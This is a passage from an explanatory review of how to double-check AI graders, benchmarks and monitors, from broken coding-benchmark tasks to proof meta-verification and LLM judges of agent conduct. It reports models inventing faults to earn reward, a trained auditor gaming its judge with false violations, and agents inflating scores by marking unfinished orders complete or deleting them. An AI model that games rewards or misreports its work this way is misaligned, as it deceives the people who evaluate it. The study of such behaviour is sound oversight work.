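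In the same publication, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

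"Broken" tasks include those whose tests are so weak that an incomplete solution passes. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other broken tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark, have a main fault that could make a correct solution fail. Models can still pass some of these. The best pass rate that OpenAI mentions is 80.3%, and if 30% of tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

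Both reviews looked only at flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults that the filter missed. No independent group has checked either audit. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because the benchmarks are used to evaluate its models and it can discount a failure if the test was faulty. Anyone can check the published examples against the public code, but the overall percentages depend on OpenAI's judgement.

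### Searching agents' transcripts for flaws

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) looked for benchmark flaws by examining transcripts, the full logs of agents' messages and tool calls. They confirmed several flaws in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code of published research and report the results. In one task, agents had to give the colour of a line in a plot. The expected answer was "blue", and the scorer rejected "light blue" and the numerical code for a matching colour. Other tasks required a decimal number but didn't specify how many digits to give.

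The researchers wrote prompts, which they call scanners. Each prompt tells a language model to read a transcript and grade it for one kind of flaw, from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether agents pass). For unclear answer formats, a 3 means an agent gave a functionally correct answer but still failed.

After fixing the prompts, they ran the scanners with two models on transcripts from five benchmarks. Human reviewers then graded a sample that included both flagged and unflagged transcripts. They gave 742 grades, each for one transcript and one kind of flaw, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. A grade of 2 or more counted as a flaw. The researchers weighted the results to estimate precision and recall for all the transcripts:

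| Flaw | Wrong result it can cause | GPT-5.4: precision / recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear answer format | Correct answer fails | 37% / 25% | 31% / 45% |
| Broken tool | Capable agent fails | 16% / 74% | 12% / 17% |
| Answer easy to guess | Agent passes without doing the task | 62% / 93% | 69% / 44% |
| Access to the answer | Agent passes without doing the task | 39% / 70% | 62% / 42% |

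The scanners were least precise on the two flaws that produce false reports of failure. Reviewers confirmed about a third of the flags for unclear formats and at most one in six for broken tools. The recall estimates are also uncertain. For example, the 74% estimate for broken tools is based on ten confirmed cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 100%.

Many false flags came from missing context. CORE-Bench leaves software packages uninstalled because setting them up is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported the resulting errors as broken tools. In a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 gave the highest severity rating to a transcript in which a customer learned which order contained a tablet, because it misclassified an ordinary reply as a leaked answer. The reviewers gave the transcript a 0.

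An unclear instruction may also have no effect on the result. One security task required the agent to send a file's contents in the form {'file_path': 'file_content'}. The agent first sent the literal word "file_path", then tried the file's actual path and passed. GPT-5.4 graded this 2 (a clear flaw), but the reviewers graded it 1 (a potential flaw).

The human grades are an imperfect reference because the reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them, and Mohl and colleagues note that reviewers often had reasonable disagreements. Some faults also don't appear in transcripts, such as a mistake in a scoring program that the agent never sees. The researchers calculate that to rule out a flaw rate above 5%, reviewers who catch 80% of flaws must find none in about 75 transcripts, while a scanner that catches half must find none in about 120.

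The study offers some independent support for OpenAI's findings. In SWE-bench Verified, it found reasonable fixes that failed because of unstated directory names and hidden tests that nobody could have inferred from the issue. These cases confirm that the benchmark contains such faults, but they don't show how common the faults are.

### When the network's answer looks reasonable

A robustness requirement treats the original image's label as correct for every image within a distance ε of the original, but some of those images may look like something else.

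Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, separate these cases with an oracle, such as a human expert, that gives each image x′ a set of acceptable labels O(x′). A counterexample x′ is a true positive if the network's predicted class, N(x′), is not in O(x′), and a false positive otherwise.

In one example, the verifier α,β-CROWN altered a handwritten 0 within the permitted distance, and the network classified the result as a 6. The altered image resembles a 6, so both 0 and 6 are acceptable labels and the counterexample is a false positive. In another example, the network classified an altered 1 as a 3. The image still looked like a 1, so this counterexample is a true positive.

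The verifier found thousands of counterexamples, too many for people to inspect. The researchers therefore used other neural networks in place of the expert, nine for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 13 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs). A label was acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, predicted it. The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. These rates match the counts for only one network and one value of ε in each dataset. Across all the networks tested, the counts give 5.7% and 3.4%.

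They then inspected the counterexamples for those two networks by hand:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the substitute | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, true positives on inspection | 13 | 4 |
| False positives that the substitute missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives after inspection | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports 12.86% for MNIST, but its counts give 11.4%, which matches its statement that 88.63% were true positives. By either figure, the substitute was a poor second checker. On MNIST, it identified only 35 of the 79 false positives and would have dismissed 13 genuine violations.

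The researchers also changed the requirement to allow any label that the substitute had accepted for the original image. On the same MNIST network, 22 of the 682 counterexamples (3.2%) were then false positives on inspection. But the verifier could prove the new requirement for only 307 images, compared with 294 for the old one. It still found a violation for most images, so the network was fragile under both requirements.

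The new requirement can also hide violations, because it applies the original image's labels to every variation. If the original could be a 1 or a 7, the network can classify a variation as a 7 without violating the requirement, even when that variation plainly shows a 1.

One objection is that this approach replaces a formula with human judgement. Two people can disagree about whether a smudged digit resembles a 6. Rerunning the network won't settle that, although it settles most other disputes outside numerical borderline cases. Someone who wants the network to pass also has a reason to find its answer justified. And if the 0 came from a cheque, even a reasonable-looking misreading would make the bank pay the wrong amount.

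The objection is fair, but the formula already depended on human judgement. Someone labelled the original image and chose ε, assuming that such small changes would not alter what it shows. That assumption was wrong for the image that looks like a 6. To make the judgement less arbitrary, several people could label the altered image without knowing the original label or the network's answer. If they all choose 6, the violation is still genuine, but the requirement's owner has to decide whether to reduce ε or accept more labels.

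### Formal statements with a missing hypothesis

In a theorem, a conclusion Q follows from hypotheses H₁ to Hₖ. A counterexample is an object that satisfies every hypothesis but not Q. If someone drops a hypothesis, more objects qualify, and Q may be false for some of them.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* to train language models to refute false statements. One of their theorems says that the minimal polynomial of √a + √b has degree four if none of a, b and ab is a square in the number system used. The minimal polynomial is the simplest polynomial with leading coefficient 1 that has √a + √b as a root.

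The researchers dropped the hypothesis that a is not a square. A model then proposed a = 1 and b = 2 over the rational numbers as a counterexample. These values satisfy the remaining hypotheses, since neither 2 nor 1 × 2 is the square of a rational number. The theorem's formula gives x⁴ − 6x² + 1, but √1 + √2 = 1 + √2 is a root of x² − 2x − 1, which has lower degree. The counterexample refutes the statement without the dropped hypothesis but does not affect the original theorem.

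For each shortened statement, a language model wrote a small Python program to act as verifier. It checks whether a proposed object satisfies each remaining hypothesis and contradicts the conclusion. One of the researchers audited 177 counterexamples that models had generated:

| Verifier's decision | Counterexamples | Auditor agreed | Auditor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 | 2 |
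| Rejected | 76 | 74 | 2 |

The verifiers were therefore right in 173 cases, or 97.7%. In one of the two wrong acceptances, the object satisfied the hypotheses but did not contradict the conclusion. In the other, the model had constructed a number system incorrectly.

The two wrong rejections came from the task rather than the verifier's logic. One task's instructions showed the format `Matrix`, but the program needed `sympy.Matrix`, so the verifier rejected an answer that followed them. In the other task, the statement was still true without the dropped hypothesis. The model correctly answered that no counterexample existed, but the verifier rejected this because the dataset had labelled the statement false.

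The auditor noted that several of the 74 confirmed rejections had correct mathematics and only a wrong Python name or command. The auditor commented on just nine of the 76 rejections, so it is unknown how common this was. Zouak and colleagues also acknowledge that, with only one auditor, they could not measure how often two experts would agree.

People also omit hypotheses by accident. Problem 728 in a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks about whole numbers a, b and n such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. Both a and b must be greater than εn, and a + b must be greater than n + C log n. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems in a form that computers can check, the source left out an upper limit on a + b and the condition that ε is small.

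Without the upper limit, the problem is trivial for any ε below 1. If a = b = n, both products equal n! n!, so one divides the other, and a + b = 2n exceeds n + C log n for large n. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n for a constant C′ greater than C, which rules out this solution for large n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an early AI solution that settled one version of the vague problem, although it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version.

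A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can't detect this kind of mistake because it checks a proof only against the statement as someone encoded it (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). The second checker has to compare that statement with its source and look for a condition that excludes the proposed solution or counterexample. Like any added assumption, the condition needs justification, so it should come from the source or its author.

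### Telling a flawed requirement from an inconvenient one

Developers whose system has failed a test have a reason to blame the test. The second checker can ask whether a competent person could satisfy everything stated and still fail. If so, the requirement or its test is flawed; otherwise, the requirement may just be inconvenient.

| Case | Could a competent person satisfy everything stated and still fail? | Conclusion |
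|---|---|---|
| The tests import `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention | Yes, by putting the same code in a function with another name | Flawed test |
| The expected colour is "blue" | Yes, by answering "light blue" | Flawed answer key |
| The agent has to install missing packages | No, because installing them is part of the task | Inconvenient |
| A fix breaks a function that the task said must keep working | No, because the fix ignores a stated condition | Inconvenient |

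"Everything stated" should include what a competent person would look up. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI distinguished between ambiguity that the surrounding code could resolve and requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. If every function in a project returns dates in the same format, a test can fairly require that format from a new function.

The best evidence that the task or test is at fault is a solution that satisfies every sentence of the task and still fails. Someone who has not seen the tests should write it, because a detail missing from the task can seem obvious to anyone who already knows it.

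For a formal requirement, the checker should apply the question to the purpose behind the formula, because a network that satisfies the robustness formula can't fail it. The purpose here is to recognise the digit. A person who correctly read the altered image as a 6 would violate the formula, which suggests that the formula is flawed for that image. The question doesn't help with a mathematical statement, because a counterexample to any false statement satisfies all its hypotheses. Only the source can show whether someone left out a hypothesis. If a requirement is ambiguous, as a policy can be, its owner has to choose a reading before the checker can answer the question.

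After the owner corrects a test, the checker should run the new version on every solution graded with the old one, including those that passed. The Pylint tests, for example, may have rejected other correct solutions for the same reason, and a test that was too strict about a name may also have passed solutions with incorrect diagrams.

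## Checking the faults that a language model reports in a proof

Language models now grade proofs written in ordinary prose, which is how mathematicians usually write them. When a model reports a fault, the second checker has to read the proof at that point and decide whether the fault exists. The checker can't rerun a prose proof like a program or use a proof assistant, which can only check proofs written in its formal language.

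A model can also give a proof the right grade for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof-grading model for the AI company DeepSeek, and pointed out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that the usual training method allows this.

### The right score for an invented fault

DeepSeek's verifier receives a problem and a proof, writes an analysis that lists any faults, and scores the proof. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap. To create training data, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had another DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample.

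The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. At first the reward had two factors:

- R_format is 1 if the response contains an evaluation and a score in the prescribed form, and 0 otherwise.
- R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's.

Neither factor depends on the faults in the analysis. If a proof is flawed, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing a fault to justify it.

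For example, suppose a proof is meant to show that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. It correctly rewrites the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), notes that at least one of these numbers is even, and concludes that the product is divisible by 6. The conclusion is true, but the argument only proves divisibility by 2, so a mathematician gives the proof 0. A verifier might also give it 0 but report that the factorisation is wrong.

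The researchers' remedy was a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They first had mathematicians grade analyses written by the original verifier. They then trained the meta-verifier to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, R_meta:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_meta is 0 if every reported fault is invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all the reported faults are real, or the analysis reports none, R_meta is 1 when the analysis misstates nothing and its score fits the faults, and 0.5 otherwise.

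The table shows the rewards for four analyses of the divisibility proof, all in the correct format:

| Fault reported | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factorisation is wrong (invented) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Divisibility by 2 doesn't imply divisibility by 6 (real) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

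In the last row, R_meta is 1 even though the verifier missed a fatal error. The meta-verifier is instructed to ignore anything the analysis wrongly accepts, so only R_score penalises a missed fault. That penalty is smaller for minor faults. If the correct score is 0.5, a verifier that finds nothing and gives a 1 still earns 0.5, the same as if it had found the real fault and added an invented one.

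Shao and colleagues applied the same idea to the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to assess its own work, it tended to rate a proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on its self-assessment, which they graded with R_score × R_meta. If its proof deserves a 0, the model receives a reward of 0.24 for describing the faults accurately and nothing for rating the proof as correct.

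### How much the analyses improved

The additional reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, without changing how accurately the verifier scored proofs.

However, the meta-verifier graded this quality. The verifier had just been trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier, so some of the improvement may be specific to this grader. Shao and colleagues don't report how mathematicians would grade the improved analyses.

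The averages also don't show how many faults were invented. An average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of the analyses got a 0, or that 30% got a 0.5. Analyses that report no faults usually get a 1 automatically, so the average for analyses that do report faults was probably lower.

The meta-verifier was meant to fix a weakness that its own training also has. It lists problems in the analysis and then gives a grade, but its reward depends only on the format and the grade, so it could reject a bad analysis for an invented reason. This matters little if the grade is only used as a reward, but someone who relies on the meta-verifier's explanation should check that explanation too.

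### Labelling proofs automatically

As the proofs became harder and their errors more subtle, mathematicians needed more time to score them. Shao and colleagues replaced this work with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
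3. The procedure looks at the analyses with the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The paper doesn't give values for n, m and k. Suppose they are 8, 5 and 2, and the verifier analyses the divisibility proof. Three analyses report the real gap and give a 0, one gives a 0 for the invented factorisation error, and four report no fault. If the meta-checks confirm the three real reports and reject the invented one, the proof gets a 0, because three valid analyses are more than the required two. If only one analysis had reported the gap, the proof would have gone to an expert or been discarded.

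Four of the eight analyses in this example found nothing wrong, but they can't outvote the others, because the vote is only on whether a reported fault exists.

Voting can remove many invented faults. Suppose each meta-check accepts a particular invented fault with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of five checks accept it is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

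The threshold k lowers the risk further. If three analyses of a correct proof each report a different invented fault with the same lowest score, the probability that at least one fault passes its vote is about 16%, while the probability that at least two pass is about 1%.

Both calculations assume independent errors, but the same model runs all m checks with the same instructions. If something about an invented fault misleads the model every time, the five checks are no better than one, and the probability stays at 0.2 however many checks it runs. Requiring two valid analyses wouldn't help much either if both contain the same convincing mistake.

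Voting can also make a false dismissal more likely. If a single check by the meta-verifier confirms a subtle but genuine fault only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent checks confirms it only about 32% of the time. If none of the analyses then has a confirmed fault, the flawed proof receives a score of 1.

The procedure fully replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues state that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no numbers.

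### Is reviewing a fault easier than finding one?

The procedure relies on the claim that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. In the divisibility example, the checker only has to multiply out (n − 1)n(n + 1) to test the alleged factorisation error, whereas someone looking for faults has to examine every step.

Other faults are harder to review. If the reported fault is that a proof never establishes some fact, the checker has to read the rest of the proof to make sure no other step does. Confirming the report may then take almost as much work as grading the proof. Shao and colleagues support their claim with their experience of labelling, not measurements.

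In a related experiment, reported in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some participants answered a question directly. Others wrote a critique after reading two of these answers with their reasoning, and a third set also read two critiques. Everyone had to choose an answer to the original question.

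Each task had 64 questions. The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote among critiques that together took about as much effort as a critique of critiques.

| Task | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
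| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level in every task, and people also needed less time in four of the five tasks. But the advantage over a vote of equal effort was small. Each question counts for 1.6 percentage points, so even the largest difference, in mathematics, was fewer than three questions.

Reviewing also helped people with questions too hard for most of them. On these mathematics questions, participants got 43.8% right on their own and 70.3% after reading critiques by Qwen2.5-72B, a language model. The critiques were right 61.7% of the time, so people weren't just copying them.

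Adding another level of critique did not consistently improve accuracy. When people reviewed other people's work, accuracy rose again in both tasks that Wen and colleagues extended. When people reviewed language models' work, accuracy fell in both mathematics comparisons and in the English test with a smaller model. Each decline was only one to three questions, so these results don't show that a further level is harmful. Wen and colleagues also found that language models had notable difficulty with higher-order critiques.

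The participants chose among given answers to exam questions, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a reported gap in a proof exists. Someone can choose the right answer after reading two critiques even if both contain invented faults.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to meta-verification in *ScalePRM*. They compared ways of producing labels to train models that mark each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect. In one method, a language model checked a solution, criticised its own check and merged the two. In another, the model checked the solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step.

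The researchers scored each trained model by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions. Models that only output judgements scored 63.9 when trained on labels from a single check and 67.5 when trained on labels from step-by-step voting. The researchers also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Voting agreed with these hand labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

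All the methods, including self-criticism, improved on a single check, but adding criticism to voting helped little. Voting on the overall verdict gave a score of 66.6, and criticising the winning check raised it to 66.9. For models that also explained their judgements, the criticism lowered the score from 65.0 to 63.7. The comparison doesn't settle whether reviewing a reported error is easier than finding one, because the same model wrote the check and the criticism, and the criticism task included looking for missed errors.

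The study also found that verifiers that had been given the correct final answer tended to mark sound steps as incorrect if the solution ended with a wrong answer. They also accepted flawed steps if the final answer was right. It may therefore be better to withhold the final answer at first when checking a particular step a second time.

### Matching reported faults to expert annotations

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 proofs written by language models, mostly of university-level theorems, to avoid relying on a model's opinion of whether a fault exists. The experts identified the first fatal error (one that invalidates the argument) and any earlier recoverable errors (ones that are easy to fix). They also explained each proof's problems in a comment.

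One example is an attempted proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, then concludes in step 9 that the circle is the shortest, without having proved that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this gap as the fatal error and a sign mistake in step 5 as recoverable.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each reported fault with these annotations. A match requires the same step and essentially the same reason, and the proof's text must support the claim. An objection to step 9 because of a supposed mistake in the area formula would therefore not count. The overall result for an analysis is one of four levels:

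| Level | Credit | Example for the circle proof |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | Reports the missing existence proof and the sign mistake |
| Basic match | 0.75 | Reports the missing existence proof but not the sign mistake |
| Poor match | 0.5 | Reports only the sign mistake |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | Accepts the proof |

According to Kong and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b agreed with experts on 96.7% of these comparisons. When it judged the proofs without annotations, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. So the model was good at comparing a reported fault with a known one but poor at finding faults. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier has no expert annotations to compare with, so this result doesn't confirm their claim.

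The benchmark shows how much the reasons matter:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected, with credit for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |

Across all 11 models tested, the score for invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points on average when the models' reasons counted toward it. Even a poor match earns half credit, so the drop does not equal the share of rejections with wrong reasons. If the last column is an average of these credits, GPT-5.5-xhigh earned about 0.75 for each correct rejection. That average could come from basic matches every time or from an even split of exact and poor matches.

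GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or an unimportant choice of notation as a serious error. The passage the model flags in these cases does exist, so a second check that only looks for it in the proof would confirm the false alarm. The second check also has to determine whether the flagged problem makes the argument fail.

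Experts have to make that judgement too, and the benchmark's labels depend on where they set the threshold. The comparison counts a proof as correct only if the experts marked no errors at all, including recoverable ones. A verifier that accepts a proof with a small error therefore gets no credit, even if the argument as a whole is sound.

Kong and colleagues also used the comparison as a reward. They trained one verifier only on whether its verdict was right and another on how well its reported faults matched the annotations. On 94 held-out proofs, the two accepted similar shares of the valid proofs (65.5% and 66.1%), but the second rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones and the first 67.3%. Rewarding correct reasons may therefore also improve verdicts, though it did not for DeepSeek. The evidence is thin, because a difference of 4.8 percentage points on at most 94 proofs is fewer than five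 proofs.

### Why a system might skip the check

A meta-verifier could also work while a system is solving a problem. Many systems write a proof, have a model look for faults, and then revise the proof. If the verifier wrongly reports a fault in the factorisation in the divisibility proof, the system may replace a correct step and leave the real gap. Having the meta-verifier check the report before the system revises could prevent this.

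*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. The paper also mentions an earlier pipeline by Huang and Yang, which reached gold-medal level in 2025 by using publicly available models to verify and refine proofs.

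The Nemotron system used meta-verification only to create training data. Of the 414,890 examples used to fine-tune one version of the model, 52,016 were meta-verifications. The instructions for these closely follow DeepSeek's. One useful rule is that if an analysis finds a mistake in a step, it may call later conclusions that depend on that step unproven but not wrong. In the divisibility proof, for instance, the conclusion is true even though the argument fails.

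During the competition, two versions of the model each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. Otherwise, it selected up to 16 of the best proofs and revised them using the verifiers' critiques, without checking whether the reported faults existed.

Moshkov and colleagues don't explain why they left out this check, but their discussion of errors suggests a reason. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem. Rejecting a correct proof usually only causes a delay, because the system can still revise the proof, or submit it if it accepts no other. A meta-verifier mainly prevents wrong rejections, which this system can tolerate. But if the meta-verifier dismissed a genuine fault reported in only one of the 16 judgements, the system would accept a wrong proof.

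The researchers tested their rule on 300 proofs, using three other language models as the reference for which proofs were correct. The rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. The sample contained many difficult proofs, so these rates aren't typical. But a rule that requires unanimity can reject most correct proofs even if each judgement is fairly reliable. If each judgement has an independent 10% chance of wrongly reporting a fault in a correct proof, at least one of 16 judgements will do so for 81% of correct proofs.

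In that situation, a meta-verifier that let through only 5.8% of the false faults, as in the earlier calculation, would reduce the share of correct proofs that the system rejects from 81% to about 9%. It might be worth using where every rejected proof goes to a person.

But the vetoes are often justified. When Moshkov and colleagues read proofs with conflicting judgements, they found that the lowest judgement was often based on a substantial gap in the proof. Relaxing the rule to require only 14 of 16 judgements also raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted from 1.1% to 17%.

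In the same sample, the system accepted 25 proofs, and the reference models gave 23 of them full marks. One of the remaining two had a minor flaw. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its answer. This proof had received full marks in all 16 judgements and in eight more from a third version of the model. A meta-verifier would therefore have had no reported fault to check.

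## Checking violations that a language model reports in an agent's conduct

The evidence about an agent's conduct is spread over messages, tool calls and database changes, whereas a written proof contains everything a grader needs. The step that broke a rule may not appear in the conversation. In an example from Mishra and colleagues' flight-booking agent, a customer asked for a flight to a city without saying where the trip would start. The agent correctly asked for the departure city, but it also called the search tool with the origin left blank. Its rules forbid that call, which someone reading only the messages would not have seen.

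Long records add to the difficulty. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three language models with the majority verdict of three people on 200 cases from coding agents. The models agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as those about file reading and resource use. They agreed less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action in a long log and judging the combined result.

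Many rules also need interpretation, including the booking agent's rule that the customer must confirm any change first. Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo next Friday, and the agent finds one, summarises it and books it at once. One reader might accept the request itself as confirmation, but Mishra and colleagues would call the booking a violation because the customer never confirmed that flight at that price.

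### The judge of the flight-booking agent

The agent has eight tools. Four only read data, and the others hold, book, change or cancel a trip. Of the agent's 20 rules, 16 have a deterministic predicate, a small program that checks the tool calls, their outputs, the agent's replies and the database for violations. One predicate checks whether a booking's destination is on a restricted list.

The other four rules, which seemed to need judgement about language, require the agent to mention upgrades, suggest a return flight when one is plausible, get confirmation before making changes, and keep internal pricing codes secret. An LLM judge received the rule, part of the conversation and the tool evidence, and returned a verdict with a one-sentence reason. The researchers at first tested only whether the judge was consistent. On 50 conversations, repeated calls gave the same label more than 90%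 of the time.

Two of the study's authors later labelled 208 cases to compare the judge with people, and disagreed with each other on one. The judge reported violations in 159 of the remaining 207 cases; 121 of these reports were false and 38 were genuine. Of the 48 cases it did not report, 4 were violations.

| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reported a violation | 38 | 121 |
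| Judge reported none | 4 | 44 |

The judge's precision was therefore 38/159, or 24%, and its recall was 38/42, or 90%. Its verdicts matched people's in 82 of the 207 cases (39.6%). A program that never reported a violation would have matched in 165 cases (80%) but missed all 42 violations.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two raters who flagged 77% and 20% of the cases at random would agree on about 34.1% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond this level divided by the most that is possible:

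κ = (0.396 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341) ≈ 0.08.

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people reached 0.985, so the rules were clear enough for them to apply consistently. But they also wrote the study, so they probably shared an understanding of the rules that outsiders might lack.

The judge's precision was 65% for the rule on mentioning upgrades, 18% for internal pricing, 12% for return flights and 0% for confirmation. But the confirmation rule is probably the easiest of the four to check with a program, because an agent can break it only by calling a tool that changes something. In one set of 50 test conversations, the agent made 461 searches, six holds and three bookings, so it had at most nine opportunities to break the rule.

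### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

The judge's errors also affected the training of the auditor, a small language model that Mishra and colleagues were training to play a customer and lead the booking agent into violations. The auditor earned a reward for each violation that a predicate or the judge reported. The reward depended on severity, with a weight of 4 for missing confirmation and 0.5 for failing to mention an upgrade. Before the discount for repeated violations, a false report of missing confirmation therefore earned eight times as much reward as a genuine report of failing to mention an upgrade.

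The training method GRPO makes messages more likely if they receive more reward than others in the same group. During GRPO training, the number of confirmation violations reported by the judge rose from 133 to 302, but the rule's deterministic predicate confirmed none of them. The auditor had learned to produce conversations that misled the judge. The researchers saw no such rise with DPO, a method that uses only which message in a group received the most reward and which the least.

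They then scored all the auditors again using only deterministic predicates. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of the 20 rules that the agent broke at least once in 50 test conversations. For the best auditors, coverage fell from 60% to 55%, or from 12 rules to 11, because the confirmation rule no longer counted as broken. A larger, untrained model stayed at 35%, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

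Coverage changed so little because one genuine violation of a rule is enough for that rule to count as covered. False reports affect the total number of violations much more. One GRPO-trained auditor had 1,176 recorded violations per 100 conversations under the original scoring. In a separate test with deterministic scoring, an auditor trained by the same method had 144. False alarms may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures may come from different stages of training and the predicates can miss violations that depend on wording.

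### Exploiting a score or failing honestly

An agent's ordinary mistakes can also look like reward hacking, a form of misconduct in which an agent raises a measured score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. Both can produce the same inflated score. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether language models can tell them apart.

In the experiment, an agent has to record the correct delivery details for a list of orders. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The tools let it mark an order complete without doing the work, or remove an unfinished order from the list. To label each run, Kezendirane replayed the recorded actions, undid the suspected manipulation and recalculated the score. Three scripted runs with six orders illustrate the method:

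| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders recorded correctly | Score after undoing any manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six, three of them with mistakes, and marked all complete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Recorded three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded three and removed the others from the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last column separates the honest failure from the two exploits. The labels describe behaviour, so they don't show whether an agent meant to cheat or was confused.

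The models that monitored the agent received up to three levels of evidence. The first was the task and the agent's final report. This is weak evidence, because the report from the run with removed orders is literally true, while the report from the honest failure overstates its accuracy. The second level added the full log of actions and results. The third added a list of state changes, such as which required orders the agent had removed.

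The main comparison used 60 runs by a small Llama agent, including 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. One prompt defined manipulation as the two known actions, and the other as any action that raises the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Definition in the prompt | Evidence | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Two known actions | Log and state changes | 2 | 4 (11%) |
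| Llama 3B | Effect on score | Log and state changes | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B | Two known actions | Log | 10 | 10 (29%) |
| Llama 8B | Two known actions | Log and state changes | 13 | 20 (57%) |
| Llama 8B | Effect on score | Log and state changes | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two known actions | Log | 10 | 1 (3%) |
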